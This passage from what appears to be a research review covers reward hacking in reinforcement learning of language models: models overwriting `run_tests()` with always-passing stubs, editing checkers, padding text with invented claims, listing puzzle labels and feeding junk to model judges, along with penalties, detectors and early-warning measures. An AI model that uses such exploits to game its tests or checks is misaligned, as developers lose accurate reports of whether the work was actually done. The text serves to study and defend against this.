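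GRPO's advantages help explain the difference. A passing answer gets an advantage of 2 if a fifth of the answers in its group pass, and 1 if about half pass. A hack on an easier problem therefore gets about half the reinforcement. It also competes with more common honest solutions, which GRPO favours.

When the researchers doubled the length of the runs with easier problems to 800 steps, the results barely changed, so the easier problems did more than delay the hacking. A run of that length samples 204,800 answers, which would include 184 hacks at the original starting rate and 18 at a tenth of that rate. Unless training made hacks far rarer than that very early on, the model must have exploited the loophole repeatedly even in the runs where hacking never became common.

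Wong and colleagues also tried giving partial credit for each test passed. Hacks appeared no later than they did without partial credit, and about as many runs ended up hacking. The hacks took slightly longer to spread, though the delay was small enough to be chance. The first 50 hacks also had a lower average advantage, probably because partial credit raised the average score that a hack had to beat.

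### Penalising hacks and dropping them

Amplification should stop if hacks no longer earn more than other answers. The researchers tested this with a perfect detector, which checked every answer against the real tests. In one set of December runs, they subtracted 3 points from each hack's reward, leaving the same half point that an honest failure earned, and hacking stayed near 0%.

In another set, they dropped each hack from the update, so it was neither rewarded nor penalised. Hacking still rose to 0.9%. The increase was small, but the effect was larger in the 2026 experiments, where hacking became dominant in four of ten runs even though the detector removed every hack.

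Wong and colleagues explain that the detector removed only full hacks. Answers that replaced the tests and also solved the problem stayed in the update and earned the full reward. In one of the four runs, most of the answers left in the update had replaced the tests without being full hacks. As training made replacing the tests more common, the model also replaced them on problems it couldn't solve, and those answers were hacks.

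A simple calculation shows how much dropping hacks favours this habit. Suppose the model solves 20% of problems whether or not it replaces the tests, and its replacement tests always pass.

| Treatment of hacks | Average reward if the answer leaves the tests alone | Average reward if it replaces them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Subtract 3 points | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Drop from the update | 1.1 | 3.5 |

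With the penalty, replacing the tests has no advantage. Dropping the hacks from the update removes four-fifths of the answers that replaced the tests, but the remaining fifth are all correct, so their average reward is still 3.5. The update has fewer examples, and they all push the model towards replacing the tests. In the real runs, some answers failed their own tests and stayed in the update, which would have weakened the effect.

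The hacks spread through shared parameters, even though they contribute nothing to the policy gradient. A designer who wants to drop hacks should therefore drop every answer that replaces the tests, including the correct ones. Wong and colleagues partly do this by pairing the method with an oversensitive detector, which also removes many of the related answers.

In the 2026 runs, penalties of half the correctness reward were too small to reduce hacking. A hack that the detector caught would still have earned 2 points, compared with half a point for an honest failure.

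With a perfect detector and either the penalty or the dropping method, the December models ended up better at programming than the models trained without the loophole. Nobody has explained this result, but the researchers wondered whether something like test replacement also happens when there is nothing to gain from it, or whether hacks go along with poor reasoning more generally.

### Detectors that make mistakes

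Designers seldom have a perfect detector, so the researchers also simulated worse ones by reversing some of its verdicts at random. With a detector that was right 90% of the time, the penalty led to an average hacking rate of 15% over three runs. But only one of the three had hacked, so the average probably combines one run at about 45% with two near zero. Other imperfect detectors produced the same pattern. In most December runs, hacking either stayed very rare or jumped to between 40% and 60%. (Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable, also gave mixed results, from little hacking in some runs to almost constant hacking in others.)

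The rewards suggest why the outcomes split this way. With a 90% accurate detector, nine hacks in ten earn 0.5 points and the tenth earns 3.5, for an average of 0.8. The detector also wrongly penalises a tenth of the honest answers, so an honest attempt averages

0.2 + 3r

where r is the chance of solving the problem. At the starting accuracy of 20%, this is also 0.8. Hacking and honest work are tied at the start of training, and a little luck could tip a run either way. If the model improves to 35% before hacks become common, honest attempts average 1.25 and have a clear lead. On problems that the model almost never solves, hacks stay ahead.

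In the run where the model hacked, the detector happened to miss a few hacks around step 50, which pushed the average reward for hacks above that for other answers. By about step 100, hacks made up roughly 20% of the batch, enough for their average reward to settle at the expected 0.8. This was still higher than the 0.5 given for an honest failure.

A penalty of 4 points would have lowered the average reward for hacks to −0.1, below the reward for an honest failure that the detector didn't flag. It would also have taken more reward away from every honest answer flagged by mistake. The researchers found that inaccurate detectors made the models worse at programming, and that penalizing flagged answers did slightly more harm than dropping them.

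### Other prompts and loopholes

The near-zero starting rate suggests that the model did not simply misread the prompt as asking it to write the test function, because a confused model should have made that mistake from the beginning. The researchers also tried two clearer prompts. In one, they explained that the function checks the solution and raises an error if a test fails. In the other, they stated that writing a function with this name would overwrite the evaluation. The model still learned to hack within 200 steps in both cases. With the first prompt, it hacked in only about 21% of evaluation answers, so the wording may affect how far the exploit spreads.

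They also tried two other loopholes, in which they put ten of the tests in the prompt and asked the model to return them with its solution. The model learned to tamper with these tests too. But it already did so at a noticeable rate before training, and some answers left the tests out, which could have been an oversight. They ran each variant only once.

In 2026, Wong and colleagues added a task in which the model could find the exploit with almost no exploration. The model wrote short biographies and earned points for detail, factual correctness and quality. When the three counted equally, training raised the correctness score from 0.23 to 0.49. When detail counted double, the detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96 and correctness fell to 0.11, because the model padded its biographies with invented dates, names and places. Hacking took over much earlier than in the programming task. Every extra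 claim added to the score whether or not it was true, so each small step towards the exploit raised the reward a little, as with the targets in CoastRunners.

### Repeating the result

The December experiments used only three runs per setting, presumably in part because of cost. Wong put the computing bill at $7,909 in *mitigating reward hacking through rl training interventions*. The ten-run experiments changed at least one conclusion. Dropping hacks had looked almost as good as penalising them because the increase was only to 0.9%, but it no longer did after four of ten runs failed.

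The researchers published their code, and an outside user, Michael Clark, reported that the result replicates. Another user ran the version without countermeasures and saw almost no hacking. The cause could have been a setup error or a real difference between runs.

These runs show that an exploit can spread from about one answer in a thousand to most answers in about 100 steps, even when the model gets no examples of it and no instructions to look for it. But they all used one small model with its reasoning switched off, so they don't establish how common the exploit would be at the start in a larger model. A larger model might write replacement tests more often, or it might solve enough problems honestly that hacks never gain an advantage.

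The type of loophole probably matters as much as the model. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the research group EleutherAI, describes a set of about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit. Models from the same Qwen family learned to hack these problems very slowly unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for exploits. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models don't readily carry a tendency to hack from one programming problem to another. Qwen3-4B hardly needed to carry anything over in the test-overwriting task, because the same few lines of code worked on every problem and every hack reinforced the same trick. If 26 exploits were split evenly across the problems, only about ten answers in a batch of 256 could use any particular one.

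In EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiments, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models carried hacking over to new problems much more readily than the Qwen models did. So a varied set of loopholes that barely affects Qwen could still be a problem for other models.

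## Failed, abandoned and renewed attempts to rewrite an evaluator

Qwen3-4B hardly ever replaced the tests before training. In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds* (Wu and Tang, 2026), two other small models, Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B, did so often from the first step. They gained almost nothing from it and largely stopped, then started again with replacement tests that any program could pass. Wu and Tang chose models from just before RLVR became a routine part of language-model training, so that earlier reinforcement learning wouldn't confuse the results.

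Training used GRPO on medium and hard LeetCode problems, with 16 answers to each of 16 problems per step. The rewards and the loophole were much like those in the experiments by Wong and colleagues. A model could replace `run_tests()`, although the prompt didn't tell it to, and a successful hack earned 3.5 points.

### The three phases

During roughly the first ten steps, a large share of answers included a new `run_tests()`. Most of these answers failed because the new function contained real checks that the solution submitted with it couldn't pass. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly left the tests alone and tried to solve the problems, with little success. After about step 25 they went back to replacing the tests, but the new functions only printed a message such as "All tests passed". These hacks came to dominate training. Both models went through the same phases in all five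 runs.

Wu and Tang's examples of the first phase, which they call failed hacking, look more like ordinary self-testing. Llama's test function tried three inputs and listed the right output for each. Phi-4-mini's function wrongly listed "abc" and "abdc" as not one edit apart, although inserting a "d" turns the first into the second. Someone trying to fool the checker would have no reason to include a test that their own code fails.

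The rate at which a model replaces the tests is therefore a poor estimate of the exploit's starting rate, because a replacement counts as the exploit only if it accepts wrong code. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) did 325 training runs, most on a nearly identical task, and classed a test function as harmful if it accepted a placeholder that returns 0, rejected a correct solution or was weaker than the real tests. Even this rule would count Phi-4-mini's mistaken test as harmful, because that test rejects a correct solution.

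Wu and Tang suggest that the honest phase improved the models' understanding of what makes an answer pass, which led to better hacks. A simpler explanation may be that each answer involves two choices, whether to write a test function and what to put in it. Suppose honest attempts succeed 10% of the time and only 1% of the replacement functions accept the code they come with. Writing a function then lowers the average reward, so training discourages it. But among the answers that still include one, the few that pass earn 3.5 points and the rest earn 0.5, so training increases the share that pass. Once that share exceeds 10%, writing a test function raises the average reward and the habit returns.

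### Scarce honest reward

If this is right, hacking should return sooner when honest attempts rarely succeed. Wu and Tang first tested this by replacing the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones. Phi-4-mini then kept solving problems honestly, but Llama still returned to hacking. Llama is weaker at programming. After training without access to the tests, it solved 6.8% of LeetCode test problems, compared with 15.2% for Phi-4-mini.

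They also capped the number of correct answers that could count in each update, at values from 50 down to 10 out of 256. In both models, the lower the cap, the shorter the honest phase and the sooner hacking returned. This test is stronger because the cap makes honest reward scarcer without changing the problems.

GRPO's baseline explains part of the effect, because a hack gets a larger advantage when fewer honest answers in its group succeed. A cap can have the same effect if it removes correct answers before GRPO computes the mean. In a group of 16 with one hack and eight correct answers, removing six of the correct answers would raise the hack's advantage from 0.88 to 1.53. If the cap removes them after GRPO computes the advantages, the hack's advantage stays at 0.88, but it competes with only two correct answers instead of eight.

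The easier problems used by Wong and colleagues had a similar effect. Models trained on them also ended up about 4 percentage points better at honest programming, even when they had learned to hack.

Easy tasks are not always safer. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments in which a 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote short texts to a list of requirements and earned a hidden extra reward for using the word "silver". When the model had to meet every requirement to earn the visible reward, it almost never succeeded, and half its answers contained "silver" by step 38. When it earned partial credit and could gradually improve, reaching that level took 58 steps in one version and 77 in another. When the visible task was so easy that the model earned full marks from the start, it took 47 to 51 steps.

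In the last case, every answer earned the same visible reward, so only the secret word could make one answer score higher than another. In the coding task, by contrast, a correct solution already earns the maximum reward, so a hack can't add to it. Easy problems therefore protect better against exploits that replace honest work than against exploits that earn a separate bonus.

Deng and colleagues found that hacking started earlier when training moved from easy problems to hard ones than with many other orders. They suggest that this order concentrates the hard problems, where correct answers are rare, late in training. Sampling more answers per problem also tended to make hacking start earlier.

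### How much the starting rate predicts

With everything else fixed, a higher starting rate does speed up an exploit. Prime Intellect had the same Llama model write stories about an ancient forest, each time with a different secret word:

| Secret word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
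| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% when training stopped at step 100. All these starting rates are multiples of 1 in 640, so the starting rate for "Tuesday" may come from a single story.

The starting rate is much less informative when the model or the training settings differ. Deng and colleagues found that a model that hacked more often before training could take longer to reach a point where half its answers were hacks. They therefore built a simulator that tracks each problem's chances of a correct answer, a hack or another failure, and how a reward on one problem changes those chances on others.

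They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict when hacking would take over in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training set-ups. Its average error was 11%, compared with 24% for estimates based on five real runs of each set-up. They then used it to choose four new problem orders, which delayed hacking by 97% on average relative to four standard ones.

### Lowering the reward for shortcuts

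Wu and Tang's remedy, Advantage Modification, penalises answers for which the model's internal activity resembles shortcut-taking. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences that were as alike as possible, except that one described gaming a measure and the other doing the job properly. One pair was about closing support tickets without fixing the problem. They recorded the model's internal activity at the end of each sentence, as a vector h, and averaged the differences over 60 of the pairs:

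d = average of (h_shortcut − h_proper)

All 20 remaining pairs scored in the expected order along this direction. During training, each answer gets a score h · d from the activity associated with it. (Wu and Tang describe taking h from the last token of the prompt, but that would be the same for every answer in a group, so the score presumably comes from the answer itself.) Let z be the number of standard deviations by which this score exceeds the group's mean. If z is positive, the more effective version of the method changes the reward r to

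r · (1 − α / (1 + e^(−z)))

where α sets the strength, and GRPO then calculates advantages from the changed rewards.

In the main experiments α was 2, which can make a hack's reward negative. At z = 1 the multiplier is −0.46, so a hack that earned 3.5 points ends up with −1.6, well below the 0.5 for an honest failure. With α at 1, the same hack would keep 0.9 points, still more than an honest failure earns. This probably explains why Phi-4-mini's hacking rate fell from 84% to 25% when Wu and Tang raised α from 1 to 2. The other version, which subtracts αz from the reward, worked less well. With α at 2, it would leave the hack with 1.5 points.

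The table shows how often the trained models hacked when they could overwrite the tests, and how many LeetCode test problems they solved when they couldn't.

| Training | Phi-4-mini, hacks | Phi-4-mini, solved | Llama, hacks | Llama, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Shortcut direction removed while the model writes | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
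| Advantage Modification, subtracting | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Advantage Modification, multiplying | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No access to the tests | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The method recovered much of the lost programming ability. On HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark, Phi-4-mini scored 57.3% after training with no countermeasure, 65.2% with the multiplying version and 68.2% after training without access to the tests. The multiplying version also cut hacking from 79% to 18% in Qwen3-4B and from 75% to 16% in Qwen3-8B.

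z compares an answer only with others in its group, so if all 16 answers are hacks, those that score below the group's average keep their full reward. The method therefore has to act before the exploit becomes widespread. Correct answers with above-average scores also lose their reward, but this did little damage in practice. When the models had no access to the tests, the multiplying version barely changed their LeetCode results.

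### Signs before sustained hacking

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for warning signs that appear before hacking is common. They call the ability they measured PRIME (unrelated to Prime Intellect). They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming contest problems with an incomplete set of tests. A wrong program could pass by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, ending the test process early, or adding a file that changes how the tests run.

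At each checkpoint, they showed the model the same set of programs and asked whether each one solved the task, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and whether it could pass without solving the task. Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5.

The scores for the three questions crossed a fixed threshold at about steps 27, 47 and 103. Sustained hacking, which Beigi and colleagues define as hacking in at least 25% of answers in two evaluations in a row, began at about step 164. They found the same order in the model's internal activity, a few steps earlier each time.

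They then combined the scores into one measure, PRIME, which is the share of known hacks for which the model did well on all three questions. Sustained hacking was more than 60 steps away when PRIME was about 15%, about 40 steps away at 35%, and about 20 steps away at 55%.

The score also helped predict later hacking beyond what the current hacking rate showed. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of answers were hacks, the rate 20 steps later was 5% if the PRIME score was low and 37% if it was high. But the test set consisted of hacks the researchers already knew about, so these forecasts may not carry over to exploits nobody has anticipated.

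### Changing the evaluator

At step 180, when about 40% of answers were hacks, Beigi and colleagues copied the model and continued training under different rewards. When they blocked two of the three exploits, the model switched to the one left open. After 60 more steps, that exploit accounted for 49% to 61% of all answers, depending on which of the three it was. The model got better at explaining the exploit 12 to 17 steps before it started using it more.

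After the switch to the true reward, which came from a complete set of tests, hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. The PRIME score hardly changed, staying above 70%. When the faulty tests were brought back after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

Ordinary amplification of the 3% of answers that were still hacks could explain how quickly the exploit returned, even if the model had not kept a hidden skill. In the toy model of GRPO with very large groups, an exploit takes about seven times as long to grow from 0.1% to 25% as from 3% to 25%. The observed ratio was 7.5, but the true starting rate is unknown, so the close match may be luck.

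### Learning or selection

Training could produce the warning signs by making some outputs that the model already gave occasionally more frequent. Or it could teach the model something new, such as how to work out what a set of tests fails to check.

The earliest hacks look like selection. In an example from Beigi and colleagues, the model was already using the always-equal object at step 40, but in its written reasoning it treated the answer as correct. By step 140, it acknowledged in its reasoning that the program didn't solve the task but would pass. The exploit therefore appeared well before the model's explanations of exploits crossed the threshold at step 103. PRIME may warn of sustained hacking, but not necessarily before the model discovers the exploit.

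EleutherAI saw a similar change in GPT-OSS-20B. At one early checkpoint, the reasoning behind 62.5% of successful exploits contained no words such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass". Later in training, this fell to 16.7%. The exploits seemed accidental at first and deliberate only later. Still, the upward trend in the estimated chance of deliberate hacking predicted which types of exploit would become common. But EleutherAI trained the model to imitate examples of exploits, so the order could be different in reinforcement learning. The prediction was also easy, because it mostly meant telling a model trained on exploits from models trained on ordinary data.

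The PRIME score is some evidence of learning. It rose from about 15% to 78% on a fixed set of programs, so the increase can't come simply from the model writing more hacks. It also stayed high when the true reward had nearly eliminated hacking. But the starting score of 15% is well above zero, so the model could already explain some exploits, and the score fell back to about that level when Beigi and colleagues replaced the reward with random numbers. Rewarding hacks could also have made explanations of hacks more likely, because both depend on the same parameters.

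Model size also seems to matter. A 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with a PRIME score of 10% and hacked in 8% of answers, while a 7-billion-parameter model ended with a score of 62% and hacked in 48%. The smaller model may have been unable to learn the skill, or it may have produced too few successful hacks for training to amplify. Training a model on the true reward from the start would help separate learning about exploits from generally getting better at judging programs, but Beigi and colleagues report no such run.

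## When wrong answers that pass the tests multiply and when they do not

A checker can reward wrong answers from the first step of training without those answers ever becoming more common. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) provides good evidence of this in small programming models. Zhang chose the main measures and the decision rule before collecting the data.

### Weak tests and strong tests

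Zhang trained three models, a Qwen, a DeepSeek and a Llama with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters each, on 250 short Python exercises from the MBPP benchmark. Each exercise comes with about three tests, and a later project, MBPP+, added about 105 more for each. Zhang trained each model with GRPO in two setups that differed only in whether the reward came from the original tests or from the MBPP+ tests alone. Each run lasted 400 steps, with five random seeds per model and reward.

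In the Qwen runs, programs that passed the original tests but failed the MBPP+ tests made up 14.5% of rewarded answers in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference that chance could easily explain. In samples from the untrained model, the share was 15.3%. The share also stayed flat with Llama and fell slightly with DeepSeek.

The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points in the Qwen runs. But when scored with the stronger tests on 292 held-out problems, the models trained on weak tests were only 0.20 points behind those trained on the stronger tests. The 95% upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance.

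These models improved by only two or three points on held-out MBPP problems, so training may have changed them too little for an error to spread. Zhang also ran the DeepSeek and Llama models for 800 steps, with three seeds per reward. Correct solutions kept becoming more common, and the share of wrong ones still didn't grow. The DeepSeek result is fairly firm, but the Llama runs were noisier and had about a 63% chance of missing a four-point rise in the main measure.

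Many of the programs that failed the stronger tests weren't wrong. Zhang inspected all 2,821 rewarded cases from the Qwen runs and found genuine errors in about 48% of them (95% interval: 36% to 61%). In many of the rest, the stronger tests were wrong. For example, one exercise asks for the longest run of capital letters, but its reference solution has a bug, so the tests accept only 0 for "Aaa" when the right answer is 1. Counting only the genuine errors doesn't change the conclusion, since the data rule out a rise of more than about one point over the 400 steps in all three families.

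### Why the errors stayed where they were

The models were already making these mistakes before training. Zhang sampled the three untrained models on 11 exercises where a characteristic wrong output kept appearing. Among answers that passed the weak tests and failed the strong ones, the untrained models gave that output at least as often as the trained models on nine of the 11 exercises (seven or ten with other ways of averaging). Training also did not converge on one wrong program that passed the weak tests. On the exercise with the most persistent errors, all 55 genuinely wrong programs were different.

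Training therefore seems to have selected existing errors without teaching new ones. That alone can't explain why the errors didn't spread, because the untrained Qwen3-4B already overwrote its tests in about 0.09% of answers, and that exploit became dominant.

One difference is that each MBPP error is tied to a single exercise. Suppose a mistake appears in 5% of the answers to one exercise. In one pass through 250 exercises, with eight answers to each, training rewards it about 0.4 times. A trick that works on every exercise but appears in only 0.09% of answers is rewarded about 1.8 times per pass, more than four times as often, even though it is 55 times rarer.

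The errors also have little in common. A program that mishandles an empty string doesn't share a strategy with one that miscounts capital letters, so rewarding one probably changes the model's parameters in ways that do little to make the other more likely.

Finally, a wrong program that passes earns exactly what a correct one earns. As in the toy model, the more common of the two then gains on the other. If 40% of the answers to an exercise are correct and 5% are wrong but pass, the log of the ratio of wrong to correct changes at

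(0.05 − 0.40) × (1 − 0.45) = −0.19

and the wrong programs lose ground. If 2% are correct and 30% are wrong but pass, the rate is

(0.30 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.32) = +0.19

Here the wrong programs gain at the same speed, but they already make up 94% of the passing answers, so their share can hardly rise. Zhang's data include similar exercises, where every passing answer from the untrained model was wrong. During training, about 95% of the rewarded answers to these exercises were also wrong, counting only groups with both passes and failures. Across many exercises, the gains and losses can roughly cancel. But the shares on individual exercises also barely changed, so both effects were probably small in these runs.

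Wrong answers that pass the tests stay concentrated in the exercises where they first appear, so designers can find them with little effort. Zhang sampled 16 answers per exercise before training and measured the share of passing answers that failed the stronger tests. That share predicted which exercises would later give reward to wrong programs (a rank correlation of 0.80 for Qwen). Repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 exercises would remove about half of those rewards.

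### Twenty-six different exploits

The 26 types of exploit in EleutherAI's test bed are deliberate loopholes, but they vary from problem to problem. Each problem has a checker with one weakness, a hint from which a model could work it out, and a secure checker for comparison. The easiest exploit only requires a particular string in a comment. In one of the hardest, the checker computes the expected outputs from the same inputs it gives the program, so the program can change those inputs to ones with known answers.

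EleutherAI tried many forms of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but the models learned to hack quickly only when the prompt asked for exploits. In one run, the gap between the rewards from the weak and secure checkers grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself. That gap overstated the hacking, because many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that the weak checker missed. *Countdown-Code* (2026) likewise warns that ordinary programming errors can pass visible tests and fail hidden ones. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reserves the term "reward hacking" for cases where a model actively exploits leaked information.

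EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 other types. When told to look for exploits, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen 3 32B each found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems, while Qwen's rate fell below 5%. The two models were about equally able to find new exploits, but GPT-OSS used them much more readily. Because the models were trained to imitate examples, these results don't show that GPT-OSS would learn the exploits faster through reinforcement learning, although a higher starting rate would normally help.

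Exploits can be very rare at first even in GPT-OSS. In a later EleutherAI experiment, the 20-billion-parameter model produced two exploits in about 10,000 attempts at the first checkpoint of fine-tuning. At that rate, training with batches of 256 answers would produce an exploit about once every 20 steps, and successive exploits could easily be of different types.

### Listing the trains instead of finding the rule

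A shortcut that works on many problems can spread much further. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and labels each one eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Some models instead listed each train's label, as in "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound". The ordinary checker accepts such a list because it only tests whether the resulting labels are correct.

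To detect the shortcut, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars and rechecked the same answer. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of old names fails. The test also caught lists written as rules, which count a train as eastbound if it has one of several named cars.

They gave each model 1,000 puzzles in four levels of difficulty:

| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles | Hardest puzzles solved with a real rule |
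|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 7B | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, GPT-5 chat and three Ministral models | 0 | 1–14% |

The results in Helff and colleagues' table are less clear-cut than their conclusion that the shortcut is specific to models trained with RLVR. Both OLMo-3 models had RLVR training but never used the shortcut, and GPT-5 mini used it at higher effort but not at low effort. Helff and colleagues also had to presume which GPT models had undergone RLVR.

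Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the puzzles for about 500 steps, rewarding one with the ordinary checker and the other with the check that renames objects. When the ordinary checker gave the reward, the scores from both checks rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept climbing while the renamed score levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. When the renamed check gave the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

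The two runs differed only in the checker, so the ordinary checker very probably caused the shortcut to spread, although Helff and colleagues report only one run with each. They don't report how often the model listed labels before training, so the first 250 steps may have gone into either discovering the shortcut or amplifying it.

### One trick for many prompts

Listing labels works on every train puzzle, whereas each MBPP error works on only one exercise. This is probably the most important difference between the two cases, but no experiment has varied it alone. A clean test would compare two runs that reward the same number of wrong answers, with a single trick able to earn all of those rewards in only one run.

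The closest evidence comes from Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models on decimal arithmetic and added errors to a perfect checker. When the checker accepted a random half of the wrong answers, Qwen3-1.7B still reached 82.2% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under the perfect checker. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The random errors rewarded no particular behaviour, but the model could include "python" in its answer to every problem. It learned to write Python-like code and then give an arbitrary number.

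An exploit also has to be easy to repeat in order to spread. Egashira and colleagues tried accepting any answer whose length fell within a certain range. In most cases, accepting wrong answers this way only slowed training, presumably because the model had trouble hitting an exact length.

### More reward than honest work

Several experiments tested whether an exploit spreads because it earns more reward than honest attempts at the task. Egashira and colleagues changed how often the word "python" earned the reward. When it earned the reward 100% of the time, training collapsed. At 80%, learning was much slower, and the Qwen run began to collapse but started recovering after about step 100. At 50%, neither model exploited the word.

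How fast the exploit spread relative to how fast honest work improved could explain this, as with the imperfect detectors in the test-overwriting runs. The models began with about 20% accuracy, so a wrong answer that earned the reward half the time initially had a higher expected reward than an honest attempt. But honest accuracy could pass 50% before the word became common, and the exploit then lost its advantage. If the word always earned the reward, an honest attempt could never have a higher expected reward.

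Egashira and colleagues also tested about 60 three-token phrases, with one run for each. They measured whether answers containing a phrase were better or worse than average before training, judged by the perfect checker. These are four of the phrases they tested on OLMo3-7B:

| Phrase that always earned the reward | Share of answers before training | Average true advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
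| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

A common phrase that appeared with wrong answers ruined the model, which learned to repeat its instructions. A rarer one disappeared, probably because correct answers without it spread first. Phrases that appeared with correct answers spread, but they limited accuracy because every answer containing them received full reward, even if it was wrong.

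In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested starting rate and reward together. They used language models as judges, some of which accept junk answers such as a lone opening brace or "Thought process:". The policy rarely wrote such junk, so they first mixed 14 kinds of it into the policy's fine-tuning data. They then multiplied how often the policy produced each kind by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where junk took hold, the kind with the highest product took hold first. Ranking the kinds by the judge's acceptance rate alone identified the right one in only six of those runs.

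Junk took hold in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of 12 on easy ones. An accepted junk answer received about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones. The acceptance rate mattered more later, because once one kind of junk filled most of a group, only a kind that the judge accepted more often could displace it. This happened in several runs.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, found a similar pattern when they trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain access-control decisions, a task where they could calculate exactly which reasons mattered. When the checker didn't penalise irrelevant reasons, the model could earn more reward by padding its explanations. In one example from late in training, it cited eight features when only three determined the decision. The true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667 with this checker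 but rose to an average of 0.871 with an exact one. They found no harm from checkers that made mistakes but still ranked better explanations above worse ones.

### Model family

The evidence on whether model family matters is mixed. Zhang found no growth in any of three families, and Egashira and colleagues saw the same collapse with "python" in Qwen and OLMo. EleutherAI found a large difference between Qwen and GPT-OSS, but only after imitation.

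Qwen models can learn to hack, as Qwen3-4B did when it learned to overwrite its tests. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe an experiment in which six models saw seeded examples of hacking and only two, both Qwen models, took it up. They note that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, so comparisons between model families are scarce.

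A model's earlier training can matter as much as its family, because it changes which behaviours the model samples. In the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model never wrote "python" during training, even though the loophole was open throughout. It learned arithmetic about as well as it did with a perfect checker.

### Length of training

A short training run can end before an exploit appears. If Helff and colleagues had stopped at step 200, they would have seen almost no difference between their two checkers. They also compared OLMo-3 32B with OLMo-3.1 32B, which had longer RLVR training. The number of shortcuts rose from 0 to 13, a difference unlikely to arise by chance, but this was only one pair of released models.

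Zhang tested the effect of training length more directly by doubling the run, and the MBPP errors still didn't spread. More training steps help an exploit spread only if training reinforces the exploit more than the alternatives, or if the exploit needs more time to appear.

Lyu and colleagues' results suggest roughly how long a very rare exploit might need to take hold. In their main runs, each kind of junk answer that took hold had first earned between 234 and 804 rewards. When they trained without seeding against a judge known to be exploitable, the policy wrote only five junk answers in 300 steps. At that rate, it would need about 14,000 steps to write 234, even if the judge accepted every one.

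## Exploits planted by distilled examples, documents and hints

Lyu and colleagues deliberately put junk answers into their fine-tuning data because the policy rarely wrote any by itself. Developers can do the same by accident when they fine-tune a model on another model's solutions. A model can also learn about an exploit from documents that describe it or from a hint in the prompt.

### A number puzzle with an editable checker

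*Countdown-Code* uses a version of the numbers game Countdown, in which the model has to combine a few numbers into an expression that equals a target, using each number exactly once. For example, if the numbers are 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target is 57, one answer is 83 − 96/6 − 10.

The model receives two Python files. `solution.py` contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and `test.py` contains the function that checks the expression. The model must return both files and is told in the prompt that it will earn a reward only if the test passes. Because it returns both files, it can cheat by changing the numbers or the target until an easy expression fits, or by rewriting the checker to accept anything.

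The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test accepts the returned solution. The true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original puzzle, which a few lines of code can check exactly. An answer is a hack if it earns the proxy reward but not the true one. A wrong answer can pass here only if the model has edited one of the files, whereas in Zhang's MBPP runs a program with an ordinary bug could pass weak tests.

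The researchers first trained eight Llama and Qwen models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using GRPO and the proxy reward. Six improved at the puzzle and didn't exploit the loophole. The other two, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack without any examples.

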